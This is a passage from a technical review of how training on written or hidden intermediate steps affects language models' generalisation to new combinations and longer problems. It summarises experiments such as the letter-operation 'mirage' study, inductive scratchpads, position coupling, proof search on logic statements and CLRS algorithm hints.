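| Follow 2 relations in a row | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the entity that meets 2 conditions | 1% | 0% | 93% |
| Find the entity that meets 3 conditions | 7% | 0% | 84% |

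Both kinds of model scored 100 percent on the same tasks with familiar entities. Steps made little difference to finding the largest value, which answer-only models could already do, but they determined whether the model succeeded when it had to follow relations in sequence. The sorting scores include partial credit for entities in the right place.

In the last task, which Pengmei and colleagues call *intersection*, the model must list the entities that meet each condition and then name the one that appears on every list. The model usually wrote the lists correctly but could not pick out the common entity. They attribute this to the greater computation the task requires. Writing the steps in other formats did not help.

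Another explanation is that the last step was unfamiliar. Comparing and sorting use numbers, and the same range of numbers occurs with both groups of entities. Intersection requires the model to match the entities themselves, and it had never practised this with the test entities, even though it knew the facts it needed. The last step may also have been too large.

Pengmei and colleagues found that, partway through training on comparison and sorting, models often gave the right answer after writing wrong steps. The gap between answer accuracy and step accuracy later closed, but this took longer on harder problems. A model can therefore find a shortcut to the answer even when its training includes the correct procedure.

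### The case that the steps are a mirage

Zhao and colleagues argue that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. Their main experiments use the two letter-string operations described earlier. F1 moves each letter thirteen places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. They trained models from scratch on problems that require two operations. Each worked solution contains the string after the first operation, the name of the remaining operation, and the answer.

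The models solved every new string when the pair of operations had appeared in the training data, but when the pair was new, they got almost no solutions right from beginning to end.

| Pairs in training | Test pair | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
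| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the top two rows, the models performed the first operation correctly and then gave the wrong answer. In the bottom two, they carried out the operations in the order they had practised instead of the order in the question. The answer was still right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues conclude from both patterns that the models were copying the closest solution they knew.

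The models trained on four-letter strings, described earlier, produced no correct solutions for strings of two, three, five or six letters. Models trained on only one number of operations also failed on other numbers, including smaller ones. For example, when asked to apply F1 once to AABD, a model trained on two operations wrote an overlong intermediate step and then returned AABD, the result of applying F1 twice.

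Zhao and colleagues tested changes of format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question. The score of a fine-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion weights, fell from 100 percent to 32 percent at a noise level of 5 percent, and to 1 percent at 30 percent noise. Inserting a meaningless symbol usually did the most harm. It is unclear what a good model should do in that case, since nothing in training determines how F2 should treat a symbol that is not a letter.

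The models quickly learned to solve a new pair even when examples of it made up only about 0.015 percent of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch because it extends the range of familiar problems without giving the model a general method.

They also prove a bound on how badly a model can do on new data:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a sampling term.

B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. This distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. For any combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore rules out neither total failure nor complete success. Δ is also 1 for Atom-Task when the model trains on three steps and is tested on nine, yet the model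 solved 79 percent of the nine-step problems.

### A reply to the mirage study

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a reply to the study, the blogger Sean Goedecke argues that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about large language models. He also argues that applying a fixed list of operations is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. He further objects that the study does not compare the models with people, who he says also reason badly outside their own field.

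The objection about size is now much weaker, because Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models with up to 3 billion weights and fine-tuned pretrained ones with 8 and 14 billion. The point about computation is a good reason not to apply the results directly to models that try several approaches and correct themselves. But it doesn't explain the failure, since a fixed procedure ought to be the easiest kind to learn from worked steps. The comparison with people is relevant to whether "mirage" is a fair description, but has little to do with whether the models can combine operations.

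### Why the experiments disagree

Pretraining alone does not explain why the results differ, even though Liang and colleagues started from a pretrained model and Zhao and colleagues mostly did not. Pretraining was not sufficient when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which solved only 8.5 and 0.01 percent of problems with a new pair. It is not necessary either, since Yao and colleagues succeeded with models trained from scratch.

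The amount of fine-tuning may matter more. By their reported settings, Zhao and colleagues showed their pretrained models about 3 million examples, counting repeats, while Liang and colleagues showed theirs about 5,000 three-step chains. Training for as long as Zhao and colleagues did on a few narrow patterns could override more general skills the models started with.

In the main experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the models never saw F1 or F2 alone. In *Atom-Task*, though, the model trained only on three-step chains did well without single-step problems. Single-step training is also not enough by itself. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reports that a model trained from scratch on single functions failed to combine them, while models trained on 30 to 100 combinations of five functions, writing out each step, generalised almost perfectly to 3,125 unseen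 ones.

The written steps have similar content in the two studies. Both formats include the current string and the operations still to do. The model could have found the right answer from the written step alone, so its failure means it was using something else.

An experiment in Zhong's *emergent reasoning* (2026) shows why this is possible. A small Transformer learned to simplify an arithmetic expression in two stages. It could reach perfect accuracy by reading the written intermediate step, by recomputing everything from the question, or by a mixture of the two. To tell these apart, Zhong and his students changed the numbers in the intermediate step and checked whether the answer changed too. It usually did when the training data was clean. When the training steps contained many more errors than the questions, the model learned to ignore the steps. A model can therefore write a correct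 step and still give a wrong answer. However, the steps in the mirage study were clean, so noise does not explain its result.

The most convincing explanation is the variety of combinations in the training data. Suppose the data contain F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2, but not F1 F1. Every training question that begins with F1 then has F2 second, so a model can fit all of them with the rule "after F1, always do F2", without reading the second operation. On F1 F1, that rule produces a correct first step and a wrong answer, which is what happened. If the training data contain only one pair, the names of the operations carry no information.

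The few correct answers support this. Zhao and colleagues traced them to strings such as ANAN, which F1 and F2 both turn into NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings give the same result under both operations. A model that always used the wrong operation would therefore be right 0.006 percent of the time, which rounds to the reported 0.01 percent.

The shortcut does not explain all of the models' correct answers. Zhao and colleagues also replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string. The same kind of rule would then be right on about 4 percent of strings, but the models were right on 9 to 10 percent.

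In the more successful experiments, many different operations or relations could follow one another, so such a rule would have failed during training.

| Experiment | Starting point | Variety in training | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Untrained | One to three pairs of operations | Almost no complete solutions correct |
| *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* | Untrained | 30 to 100 combinations of five functions | Almost perfect |
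| Yao and colleagues | Untrained | Two-hop questions from a world with 200 relations | Near-perfect |
| Liang and colleagues | Pretrained | Chains of five operations | 79 percent at nine steps |

Models trained on steps also seem to need less varied training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found that, on the more diverse of its two benchmarks, these models needed fewer distinct combinations than answer-only models.

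This makes the quick repair in the mirage study easier to understand. A handful of F1 F1 examples would be very little data for learning an operation from scratch, but it could be enough to rule out "after F1, always do F2". The models may have learned the operations well but learned a poor rule for choosing between them. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues varied the number of operations while keeping everything else fixed. Adding operations to the letter task one at a time, and holding out a single pair each time, would test this explanation.

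## How should the steps be written?

Written steps carry over best to longer problems when each step depends on only a few pieces of text and the network can find those pieces in the same way at every length. Several formats meet these conditions, and some let a network solve problems two to six times as long as the longest in its training data. However, the designer has to know a good deal about the solution in advance.

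The cycle task shows how much the format matters. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on graphs of 24 nodes. The marked nodes were either 6 links apart on one large cycle or in separate cycles of 6 and 18 nodes, with the path starting in the smaller one, so every path took 6 steps. The model failed on 12-step paths. The test graphs also had 24 nodes, which made the questions no longer than those in training, so the problem lay in the longer scratchpad.

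### Keeping only the latest state

An inductive scratchpad hides the older states. If Q is the question, s[i] is the i-th state and g is the step function, then

s[1] = g(Q, ∅) and s[i+1] = g(Q, s[i]).

One special token separates the question from the states, and another separates each state from the next. In the earlier example, the links are a→x, x→q, q→a and n→y, y→t, t→n, and the marked nodes are a and t.

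| Text the network can use | What it writes |
|---|---|
| The question | a |
| The question and a | x |
| The question and x | q |
| The question and q | a, then the answer 0 (not connected) |

In the last row, the link from q leads back to a. The question names a as the starting node, so the network can stop without a list of the nodes it has visited.

To keep the network from using older states, Abbe and colleagues add an attention mask that hides every state except the latest. They also reindex each new state, giving it the position numbers it would have if the older states had never existed. For training, a program can cut the solution into separate examples, one for each row of the table. Alternatively, it can keep the solution in one piece and write each state twice, first as a target and then as the input for the next state, counting errors only on the first copy. A 12-step path then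 consists of pieces that look like those of a 6-step path, and the model generalised to the longer paths.

This comparison is clean because both scratchpads list the same nodes. Yang and colleagues (2026) later confirmed on a different task that hiding old text helps, by having a model solve each subproblem in a fresh context.

A positional encoding that measures only the distance between tokens would probably not be enough. Abbe and colleagues point out that the distance from the current state back to the question grows with every step. Information from older states can also leak through, because if each layer lets a token use the previous D tokens, after six layers it can depend on text up to 6D tokens back.

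#### When the question gets longer too

Parity and addition are harder to extend because a longer problem also has a longer question. The models in these experiments learned a separate vector for each position, so they needed practice with every position that a test question might use. For parity, Abbe and colleagues scattered the bits at random over 60 slots and left the other slots blank. With 12 slots, the string 0 1 1 0 0 1 might become `_01_10_0__1_`. Each state gives the slot of the next bit, its value and the parity so far:

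| Slot | Bit | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

One of the two addition formats uses blanks in the same way. The other pads each number with random characters to a fixed length and rotates it by one place at each step. For 46 + 98, the states are:

| First number | Second number | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
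| `fs$46` | `ih$98` | `$kckn` | 0 |
| `6fs$4` | `8ih$9` | `4$kck` | 1 |
| `46fs$` | `98ih$` | `44$kc` | 1 |

A final state adds the last carry and gives `144$kc`, with the answer to the left of the dollar sign. The next two digits to add are always at the right-hand ends of the numbers, and the state has the same length whether the numbers have 4 digits or 26. The question is also treated as a state, so the network has no access to it after the first step.

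| Task | Input format | Longest in training | Longest solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Blanks among the bits | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits |
| Addition | Blanks among the digits | 10 digits | 18 to 20 digits |
| Addition | Random padding and rotation | 4 digits | 26 digits |

The ranges reflect differences between training runs that varied only in their random seed. The results were also sensitive to settings that control overfitting.

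It's hard to tell how much of the gain on addition comes from hiding older states and how much from the input format. Other researchers, cited by Abbe and colleagues, used a similar scratchpad without hiding older states and extended addition only from 10 digits to 12 or 13. But they also used a different model and input format.

### How much should one step do?

Breaking a calculation into smaller steps makes each step easier, but it also lengthens the scratchpad and creates more chances for error. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues tested this trade-off on parity in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025). Their scratchpads recorded the running parity after every bit, or only after every second, third or fourth bit. For the string 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, three of these would look as follows.

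| Bits per step | Scratchpad | Earlier tokens that each entry depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 0 | 5 |

All the models were nearly perfect at the training lengths, so ordinary test scores showed little difference between them. On longer strings, the models with smaller steps did better, even though they had more entries to get right.

Golowich and colleagues argue that length generalisation depends on how many earlier tokens matter for each new one. They prove that an idealised attention mechanism generalises to longer sequences if this number stays fixed and the relevant tokens stay within a fixed distance of one another. They treat the rest of the text as random noise, which is unrealistic for most scratchpads because old states look much like the current one.

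They also tested the idea without a scratchpad. Each sequence contained markers showing which bits to count, and the model had to give the parity of those bits. Models trained on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens, with at most 8 bits to count, were still nearly perfect at 500 tokens if there were no more than 8 bits to count. With more than 8, accuracy fell quickly, even at lengths seen in training.

Irrelevant bits had interfered badly in the earlier experiments by Anil and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that the markers made the relevant bits easy to recognise. The training also used PoSE, a method that skips position numbers so that the network practises with large ones.

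#### Leaving steps out

In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) randomly deleted steps from the training solutions to vary the share that remained. One of their tasks was to count the ways to cross a row of squares in jumps of one, two or three when some squares are forbidden. Another was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. In a third, the model had to recover equations from examples and use them to calculate new values.

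| Task | Answer only: familiar problems | Answer only: new problems | All steps: familiar problems | All steps: new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paths | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Increasing subsequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Equations, first shift | 39% | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| Equations, second shift | 49% | 13% | 95% | 91% |

Models trained on only 30 to 50 percent of the steps generalised worse than those trained on complete solutions. More data did not make up for missing steps. With 10 million examples, models trained only on answers solved only about 30 percent of the new path-counting and subsequence problems.

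However, neither task tests problems longer than those in training. The path-counting models were trained on rows of 20 and 40 squares and tested on rows of 30, and the subsequence models were trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and tested on lists of 10. The results show that answer-only models can fail even at a length between two they trained on. Deleting steps at random also differs from using larger steps throughout, because the network can't predict how much work the next written step will skip. The parity experiment is better evidence about step size.

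### Copying the whole working tape

A Turing machine keeps its data on a tape and changes one symbol at a time. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) modelled scratchpads on this. At each step, the network copies the previous line with a few small changes. Their format for 4324 + 139 replaces the digits it is about to add with letters, where a stands for 0, b for 1 and so on.

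| Line | Carry and result so far | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| `432e+13j` | 1, 3 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| `43c+1d` | 0, 63 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| `4d+b` | 0, 463 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| `e+^` | 0, 4463 | 4 + nothing = 4 |

This is very close to the addition scratchpad of Nye and colleagues, which also removes digits from the line once they are used. The biggest difference is probably the positional encoding, called Hard-ALiBi. It restricts some of the attention mechanisms that work side by side in each layer to the nearest few tokens, and gives the rest access to all the text but no information about position. A network can then copy a line by finding the last few symbols it has written in the previous line and writing the symbol that follows them there. This works at any length, provided the same run of symbols does not occur twice.

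Hou and colleagues trained models with 150 million weights from scratch and obtained these results:

| Task | Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | Up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | Up to 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Gradient descent on a linear problem | Up to 50 examples | 80 examples | 95% |

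A 100-digit sum takes about 100 steps, so if errors were independent, 98 percent accuracy implies that roughly 99.98 percent of the steps were right. On the gradient descent task, a model trained to give only the final result did much worse on the longer problems.

As in an inductive scratchpad, the models also had no access to old text. At test time, they could use only the latest 500 or so tokens, enough for about two lines of a 100-digit sum. The experiments therefore do not separate the effect of copying the tape from those of the positional encoding and the limited window.

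The evidence for the word "universal" in the title is weaker. Hou and colleagues prove an expressivity result: a Transformer-like program can simulate a large class of Turing machines for many steps. They also trained models on ten randomly generated machines, and the models predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. But they tested only one step at a time, so the results don't show whether errors would build up over many steps.

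Copying the tape also makes the scratchpad long. By a rough count, the scratchpad for a 100-digit sum has 15,000 characters, and doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples its length. Hou and colleagues themselves describe such scratchpads as cumbersome, and they found that accuracy on longer problems varied considerably between training runs.

#### Writing out only what the step needs

*The Imitation Game* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of imitating a Turing machine but drops the copying. The model begins each step by writing out the values that the step will use, then calculates. Each step performs a single operation, and the model writes out every pass through a loop in order.

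They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a standard pretrained model with about 7 billion weights, on 18 tasks with 100,000 short examples each. They then removed one part of the format at a time on eight of the tasks. These are the averages of their scores on problems longer than those in training:

| Training format | Medium problems | Long problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full format | 93% | 82% |
| Without writing out the needed values | 77% | 71% |
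| Without single-operation steps | 70% | 56% |
| Without writing every step in order | 66% | 55% |

Writing out the needed values helped much more on some tasks than on others, which the averages don't show. It raised accuracy from 31 to 62 percent on the longest problems that used a "greedy" algorithm, but made almost no difference when the task was to compare two numbers, presumably because the needed digits were easy to find anyway. Solutions in a bare format worked about as well as those in ordinary sentences, so the structure of the steps mattered more than the wording.

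This is an important confirmation of the earlier work because the model used no special positional encoding. The format also did better than two older methods at adding numbers of varying length, with or without decimal points. On the longest sums it scored 86.5 percent, against 35 percent for writing the digits in reverse and 24 percent for "index hints", which label each digit's place.

The approach can also work for models other than Transformers. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that state space models, a type of recurrent network, achieved perfect length generalisation on various tasks when trained on step-by-step records of tool use.

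### Giving related digits the same position

All of these formats help the network find the right input by changing the text. Position coupling leaves the text alone and changes the position numbers instead. In *Position Coupling* (2024), digits of the same place value share a number:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | | 4 | 6 |
| Second number | | 9 | 8 |
| Answer | 1 | 4 | 4 |
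| Position number | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In ordinary numbering, the distance between an answer digit and the digits it depends on grows as the sum gets longer. Coupling keeps this distance at zero, except for the neighbouring column that produces the carry. Adding a random amount to all the position numbers during training gives the network practice with the larger position numbers that long sums will need.

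With coupling, a model can add numbers many times longer than those it was trained on, without a scratchpad. Multiplication is harder when both numbers vary in length, and *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) combines coupling with written steps. For 37 × 24, its scratchpad would first give the products 37 × 4 and 37 × 2, then add them with the second shifted one place to the left. Each token has three position numbers because a digit's role changes between the two stages.

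The method requires someone to know in advance which tokens belong together. That is possible for addition, where the columns are fixed, but not for variable assignment, where the next relevant line depends on the variable's name. Golowich and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the position number of each new token along with the token itself. On chains of two to five assignments, the model generalised well to sequences up to three times as long as those in training. It performed much worse without either the scratchpad or the coupling. The scratchpad reduces the number of tokens that each prediction depends on, while the coupling makes those tokens easier to find.

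### Keeping the steps inside the network

A network can also learn to produce intermediate results in its hidden vectors rather than as text. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, tested this on networks of equations in arithmetic modulo 23. Some variables have given values, and the model has to calculate all the others. For example:

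| Pass | New values |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2, x₈₈ = 6, x₁₁₅ = 14 |
| 2 | x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂ = 22, x₉₁ = x₄₂ + x₈₈ = 8, x₅₅ = x₈₈ × x₁₁₅ = 15 |
| 3 | x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ × x₉₁ = 15, x₃₀ = x₉₁ − x₈₈ + x₅₅ = 17 |

The model runs the same small stack of layers on each pass. At pass t, the training loss penalises errors in every value that can be calculated in t passes. This is step supervision, although the model never writes the steps as text. It can calculate several values in parallel, whereas a written chain of thought has to list them one by one.

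Altabaa and colleagues convert each hidden vector to discrete symbols and back after every pass to stop small errors from building up. They also corrupt a few stored values at random during training so that the model learns to correct mistakes.

All the models trained on graphs with up to 32 variables, and a graph counted as solved only if every value was right.

| Model | Result on larger graphs |
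|---|---|
| Answers only | Failed beyond small graphs, even within the training range |
| Written chain of thought | Some success up to about 40 variables, then a rapid decline |
| Supervised hidden vectors | Better than written steps, with a gradual decline |
| Supervised discrete states | Substantially better again |
| Discrete states with error correction | Nearly perfect up to 128 variables |

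The gain from discrete states fits the theory of error growth described earlier. Correcting mistakes required more layers per pass, probably because the model has to repair the old values before it can calculate new ones.

The comparison with written steps needs some caution because, besides keeping the state in a different place, the hidden-state models reuse the same layers for every pass and can update the whole graph at once. Still, the written chain of thought was a strong baseline. It restated each equation and its values before calculating the result, and Altabaa and colleagues searched over model sizes, positional encodings and several ways of writing the steps.

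*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) found a similar advantage in a pretrained language model. On parity and variable assignment, the model generalised better to longer problems, with up to 100 updates, when it used supervised hidden states than when it used a written chain of thought.

A hidden state of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information, however. In *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts* (2025), a model produced five random numbers at each step and then had to reproduce the numbers from one earlier step. A model that passed only its latest hidden state forward was 88 percent accurate with 16 steps but 9 percent with 32. The written version scored zero with 32 steps. Keeping only the latest state works well for parity, where one bit summarises everything that came before, but much less well for tasks that require remembering a long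 list of facts.

### Has the designer already solved the problem?

To write correct steps for thousands of examples, someone needs a program that solves the task. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can compute the right scratchpad could give it to the model directly. They see only a narrow range of cases in which producing correct steps is practical for training but impractical every time the model is used. Training data may also come with explanations already written, though they expect this to be uncommon.

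The objection is strongest against claims that these networks discover algorithms. The networks still have something to learn, though, because the examples show the result of each step without stating the rule that produced it.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive scratchpad | The contents of the state and the rule for hiding old text | Finding the right input, computing the next state and stopping |
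| Turing Programs | An algorithm expressed as small edits to a line of text | Copying the line and making the correct edit |
| Position coupling | Which tokens belong together | How to combine them |
| Discrete hidden states | The values due at each pass and the number of passes | Looking up values and doing the arithmetic |

Altabaa and colleagues looked inside one of their trained models and found that the first layer copied the names of the variables in an equation, and the second used those names to retrieve the variables' values. The final part of the network added the values using periodic functions, which it had learned to use without being given them. These functions repeat every 23 units and so handle the arithmetic modulo 23. The lookup works by name and does not depend on the size of the graph, which helps explain why the model could handle larger graphs.

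Some formats also require the user to know how long the problems will be. The padded addition format needs a maximum length to be set before training starts, and the hidden-state model needs more passes for deeper graphs. Both requirements are much stronger than needing a supply of solved examples.

Designing a format by hand would be easier to justify if a model could reuse what it learned on new tasks. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on many inductive scratchpads might start using the format by itself, since two special tokens are enough to trigger it, but they did not test this. The evidence so far is discouraging, since a model that Hua and colleagues trained on one task did not get much better at other tasks that used the same type of algorithm. They also found that some commercial models, including o4-mini, could solve the study's problems well without this training,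 so a hand-designed format is not the only way to succeed.

In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), the designer does not have to specify the contents of the state. The model reasons in chunks of fixed size, and after each chunk the software clears everything except the question and a short piece of the latest text. Through reinforcement learning, the model learns to write, near the end of each chunk, whatever it will need in the next one.

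## When does training on steps make generalisation worse?

Training on steps can make generalisation worse in several ways. A long written solution gives a model more chances to lose its place and never reach an answer. A network that is given the correct earlier steps in training can learn to predict most of a solution without learning the hard part of the task. A sequential procedure can also be a poor fit for a network that could do the same work in parallel. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to find out which one caused a bad result.

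### Proofs that never end

The clearest case of written steps making generalisation worse comes from logic. Tong and colleagues built PITA, a dataset of more than 23 million statements that combine variables such as p and q with "and", "or" and "implies". A statement counts as true only if it holds for every assignment of true or false to its variables. For example, "p implies (p or q)" counts as true, but "p implies q" counts as false because it fails when p is true and q is false.

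Each statement comes with a worked proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A program finds the proof by trying possible moves in a fixed order and going back when it reaches a dead end. The models learn from a written proof that records this whole search, including the dead ends. For a false statement, the proof records a search that runs out of options.

Tong and colleagues describe a set of problems by its depth and breadth. Depth is the number of different proof states the search passes through before it reaches a verdict. A proof state lists the known facts and what remains to be proved. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, where statements that differ only in variable names or in the order of items joined by "and" or "or" count as one.

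| Set | What the statements look like | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Any mixture of "and", "or" and "implies" | Broadest, fairly shallow |
| Imply | Only "implies" | Broad, fairly shallow |
| Or | Does p appear in a list of variables joined by "or"? | Narrowest, deeper |
| Pigeonhole | Must two pigeons share a hole, given the holes each may use? | Narrow, by far the deepest |

They fine-tuned pretrained language models on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median for the set, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. They trained some models to write the proof before the verdict and others to give only the verdict. Both kinds were highly accurate on new problems within the training range of proof lengths. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder models on the longer problems. The models had 7 billion weights for the pigeonhole set and 32 billion for the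 others.

| Set | Answer only | With proofs | Proofs that never reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Imply | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Or | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Proofs helped on the broad, shallow sets and hurt on the narrow, deep ones. Tong and colleagues found the largest gap, up to 50 percentage points, on the pigeonhole set. The pattern also held for two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.

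The size of the benefit on Imply is misleading because the answer-only model had mostly learned to answer "true". In Imply, 99 percent of the training statements are true, compared with 14 percent of the longer test statements. If true and false statements count equally, the answer-only model scores 59 percent and the proof-writing model scores between 67 and 70 percent. In the pigeonhole test set, 87 percent of the statements are false, so always answering "false" would score higher than either model. But the answer-only model correctly classified all the true statements and 81 percent of the false ones, so it had learned more than to answer "false" every time.

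On the pigeonhole set, about half of the proofs reached the 32,000-token limit without ending. In one example, the model reproduced the correct proof for several thousand tokens, then numbered a state 100 instead of 59. It never recovered, although the correct proof would have ended well within the limit. About 72 percent of the proofs that did end gave the right verdict, so failure to stop explains most, though perhaps not all, of the gap with answer-only training.

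This differs from the gradual build-up of errors discussed earlier because one slip can stop the model from answering at all. Hiding old text, as an inductive scratchpad does, might reduce such slips. But a proof search has to return to earlier states after a dead end, so it can't simply discard them.

Tong and colleagues tested whether the proofs mattered mainly during training or when the model was answering. They took models already trained on proofs and continued training some to write proofs and others to give only the answer. Both groups received roughly the same number of additional target tokens.

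| Set | Median accuracy after switching to answers | Median accuracy after continuing with proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 69% | 82% |
| Imply | 30% | 57% |
| Or | 100% | 96.5% |
| Pigeonhole (smaller model) | 48% | 2% |

On the broad sets, models that wrote a proof at test time did better than models that didn't, even when both had trained on proofs. On parity, however, small Transformers could benefit from intermediate targets without writing any steps.

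Right verdicts did not always come with a correct proof. In a check of 100 statements from Imply, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict on 59, but Lean accepted every step of the search for only 23 of those. Final accuracy therefore overstates how well the model had learned to search.

It is less certain that breadth and depth themselves cause the reversal, because the four sets also differ in vocabulary, text length and how the search proceeds. In addition, the 51,000 statements in the pigeonhole set are different ways of bracketing 36 underlying conditions, and brackets do not affect whether a condition is true. If the same conditions appear among both the shorter and the longer proofs, an answer-only model could do well by memorising the answers for those 36 conditions. Its high score would then be little evidence that it could judge a new condition.

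### Why length can hurt even when every step is right

Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal in a much simpler task, where they could work out its cause. The task has B separate chains of D symbols each, so B sets the breadth and D the depth. Given two symbols, the network has to decide whether the first leads to the second. In the main version, the two symbols in a "no" example always come from different chains, so the network only has to decide whether they share a chain. Training uses pairs at most k places apart, and the test uses pairs that are farther apart.

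One network sees only the two symbols. The other also gets a list of the remaining symbols in the second symbol's chain. Both are one-layer Transformers without positional encodings. For the chain a, b, c, d, e, the second network works with text like this:

| Pair | Text before the answer |
|---|---|
| a and b, one place apart | a b, then a c d e |
| a and e, four places apart | a e, then a b c d |

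Each text contains the letter a twice and each other letter once, so a network that ignores order can handle a distant pair much like one it has trained on. The answer-only network doesn't have this advantage. Its accuracy on distant pairs fell roughly in proportion to 1/B², mostly because it output "no" when the right answer was "yes".

The list becomes a disadvantage when the chains are long. After training, the network's attention gave every symbol nearly equal weight, so it effectively worked from an average of the whole text. The only evidence for "yes" is that one symbol counts twice, and this makes less difference to the average as the text grows. For text of length L and vectors with H entries, Tong and colleagues estimate that accuracy cannot exceed

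1/2 + a term of order √H/L.

The network therefore needs vectors about four times as wide to keep the same accuracy on chains twice as long. The answer-only network needs vectors about twice as wide, because it uses two symbols however long the chain is. The experiments matched both estimates.

The analysis assumes that the list is always correct, so it shows that a long text can make the task harder even when the model writes it without mistakes. However, it does not explain the endless pigeonhole proofs. In the small task, depth affects how well a network learns its training problems, whereas the proof-writing models learned theirs well and then failed on longer ones. Equal attention to every symbol is also a feature of this task, and a larger model may be able to pick out the repeated symbol.

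### Hints that impose an order

Training on steps can also make generalisation worse when the steps don't make the output longer. The evidence comes from the CLRS benchmark, which covers 30 classic algorithms for tasks such as sorting and finding shortest paths, and represents every problem as a graph. The usual model is a graph neural network, which keeps a vector for each node, updates it repeatedly using information from other nodes, and reads the answer from the final vectors.

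The benchmark also supplies "hints", which are the states that the algorithm passes through. For bubble sort, a hint gives the current order of the items and the two items to compare next. During training, the network learns to predict the hint at each step as well as the final answer, so it receives step supervision without written text. At test time, it isn't given the hints and has only its own predictions of them.

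*Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) compared training with and without hints on all 30 algorithms. It tested three types of network, which differ in how the nodes share information, on data from a different distribution, such as larger graphs.

| Network | Average score with hints | Average score without hints | Algorithms on which hints helped |
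|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | 51.0 | 60.0 | 8 of 30 |
| PGN | 52.3 | 57.0 | 10 of 30 |
| GAT | 44.7 | 49.5 | 14 of 30 |

Hints lowered the average for every type of network, though they helped on a substantial minority of algorithms.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, suggest that generalisation can suffer because hints teach a network a slower procedure than the one it would otherwise learn. They trained networks to sort lists of up to 16 items and tracked their predictions on lists of 64. A network trained on the hints for insertion sort, which puts one item in place at a time, revised its predictions gradually, while one trained without hints settled almost all of its predictions in the first few steps. A graph network can compare many pairs of items at once, so it doesn't need to place them one by one.

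The order of items in the predicted hints was also often inconsistent with the network's final answer. The network may have learned to predict hints as a separate task, in which case training on the steps would do little to improve the answer.

#### A better way to use the hints

In Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, hints do help, but through a different training signal. The method, Hint-ReLIC, relies on the fact that most of a problem has no effect on the next step. Consider the first step of bubble sort on three lists:

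| List | First step |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | Compare 2 and 1, then swap them |
| 2, 1, 5, 3 | Compare 2 and 1, then swap them |
| 2, 5, 1, 3 | Compare 2 and 5, and leave them in place |

Adding the 5 after the 1 leaves the first step unchanged, but adding it before the 1 changes that step. Hint-ReLIC takes a training problem, adds items that leave the next step unchanged, and trains the network to represent that step the same way in both versions. This replaces the usual penalty for predicting the wrong hint. The method addresses the weakness Anil and colleagues found in parity, where extra bits disturbed steps that did not use them.

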